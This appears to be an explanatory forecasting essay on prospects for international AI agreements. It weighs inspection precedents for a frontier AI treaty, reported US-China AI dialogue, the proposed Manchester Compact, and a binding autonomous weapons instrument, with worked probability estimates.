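Sceptics point out that both governments treat frontier AI as a strategic asset, and that an inspector inside a data centre could learn about chips, models and customers. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information. Anton Leicht doubts that any agreement can bind the US government on AI, and this doubt applies most strongly to inspection.

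States have resisted inspections before. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests required, so in 1963 they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate either. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, and has since traded accusations of violations with Russia.

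The usual reply is to cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Finke argues that governments accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were unprecedentedly intrusive at the time, because they saw nuclear war as an unacceptable risk. If leaders came to fear AI as much, they might accept inspections again.

The NPT is a weaker precedent than it looks for the kind of AI treaty proposed, which would have to include inspections in the leading AI states. The NPT requires inspections only in states that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers accept some voluntarily.

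Better precedents exist. Finke considers START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, perhaps the closest model. It let each side inspect the other's missile sites. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to Scher and colleagues, and its successor expired after Russia suspended its participation. The United States and China admit inspectors to commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

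Leading states can therefore accept inspectors when they fear a rival's cheating more than their own exposure. They have usually taken many years to accept them, so the sceptics have the stronger case for deadlines before about 2030.

### What Washington and Beijing have confirmed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). Days later, Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington, and the White House announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a new dialogue on the subject to meet by November. In the Chinese account, which was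 looser, Xi told Trump that the two sides can continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (*‘Always under human control’*, Stan, 2026).

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They remained far apart on wider rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

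The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this is an American official's account of a private meeting, so a forecaster should look for the same commitment in a Chinese government text before counting it as joint.

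Channels and shared tests resemble the confidence-building and transparency measures in the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, but they are weak evidence that the later stages will follow. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987.

### Putting numbers on a frontier AI treaty

The next table uses the formula to forecast whether each of three states will, by 31 December 2030, sign a treaty that limits the training of frontier AI. All the figures are judgements.

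| Design | Chance of this design | United States signs | United Kingdom signs | Kenya signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such treaty opens for signature | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The United States and China lead a treaty with inspection | 5% | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Other states write a treaty without them | 5% | 2% | 50% | 40% |
| **Overall** | | **5%** | **6.5%** | **5%** |

The three states have very different interests but nearly the same overall chance of joining, because there probably won't be a treaty to join. Careful research on Kenya's AI policy would therefore change its forecast much less than news of formal negotiations between Washington and Beijing. If the news raised the second row to 40% and lowered the first to 55%, Britain's chance would rise to 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 35%.

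### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
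- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that these should be "the start of a conversation about global guardrails" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*), so the government has a strong reason to secure an agreed text.

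The guardrail on independent checks is the most likely to reduce endorsements. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside AI companies. China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, which supported such checks, and the United States prefers voluntary measures.

The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). A question that allows a month for late endorsements is:

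*On 31 December 2027, will the British government's published record show that both the United States and China have endorsed a text that it calls the Manchester Compact?*

If G20 leaders adopt the compact as part of a joint declaration, both countries count as having endorsed it unless one of them publicly dissociates itself. If there is no compact, the answer is no.

Suppose there is a 25% chance of no compact, a 45% chance of a soft statement of principles and a 30% chance of a text with firm commitments to independent checks. The Trump administration has endorsed only one summit text on AI, which was also the softest, so a 60% chance that it endorses a soft compact seems fair. China has endorsed most such texts, which suggests a chance of about 85%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 50% that both endorse a soft compact. For a firm text, 10% is a generous estimate. The total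 chance that both endorse a compact is therefore 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10, or about 25%, with a reasonable range of 15% to 35%.

A public American position on the compact would change this estimate most. The first occasion for the United States to take one is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the summit. Clear American backing would raise the estimate to about 60%, and outright rejection would lower it to about 5%.

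### The autonomous weapons text due by 2028

The expert group in Geneva has until the end of 2028 to draft its instrument on autonomous weapons. A question asking only whether there will be "a text" would miss the dispute over whether it should be binding. A better one is:

*By 31 December 2028, will the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree to adopt a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, or to start negotiating one?*

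The final reports of the parties' meetings decide the answer, and a treaty that states negotiate elsewhere does not count.

Britain controls the compact's wording and can publish it with whichever governments agree, whereas in Geneva the United States or Russia can block a decision alone. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his administration will probably still be in office for the last meeting before the deadline.

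Suppose there is a 12% chance that the United States drops its opposition, a 35% chance that Russia then does the same, and a 70% chance that no other state then blocks the decision. Multiplying the three gives about 3%, with a reasonable range of 1% to 6%. A non-binding agreed text is much more likely, perhaps 40% to 60%, because governments have already agreed on a definition of these weapons.

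An American decision to accept binding negotiations would raise the forecast most, from 3% to about 25%. A Russian change of position alone would raise it only to about 8%. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't justify a higher figure yet, because a government can promise to keep humans involved and still refuse a treaty that requires it.
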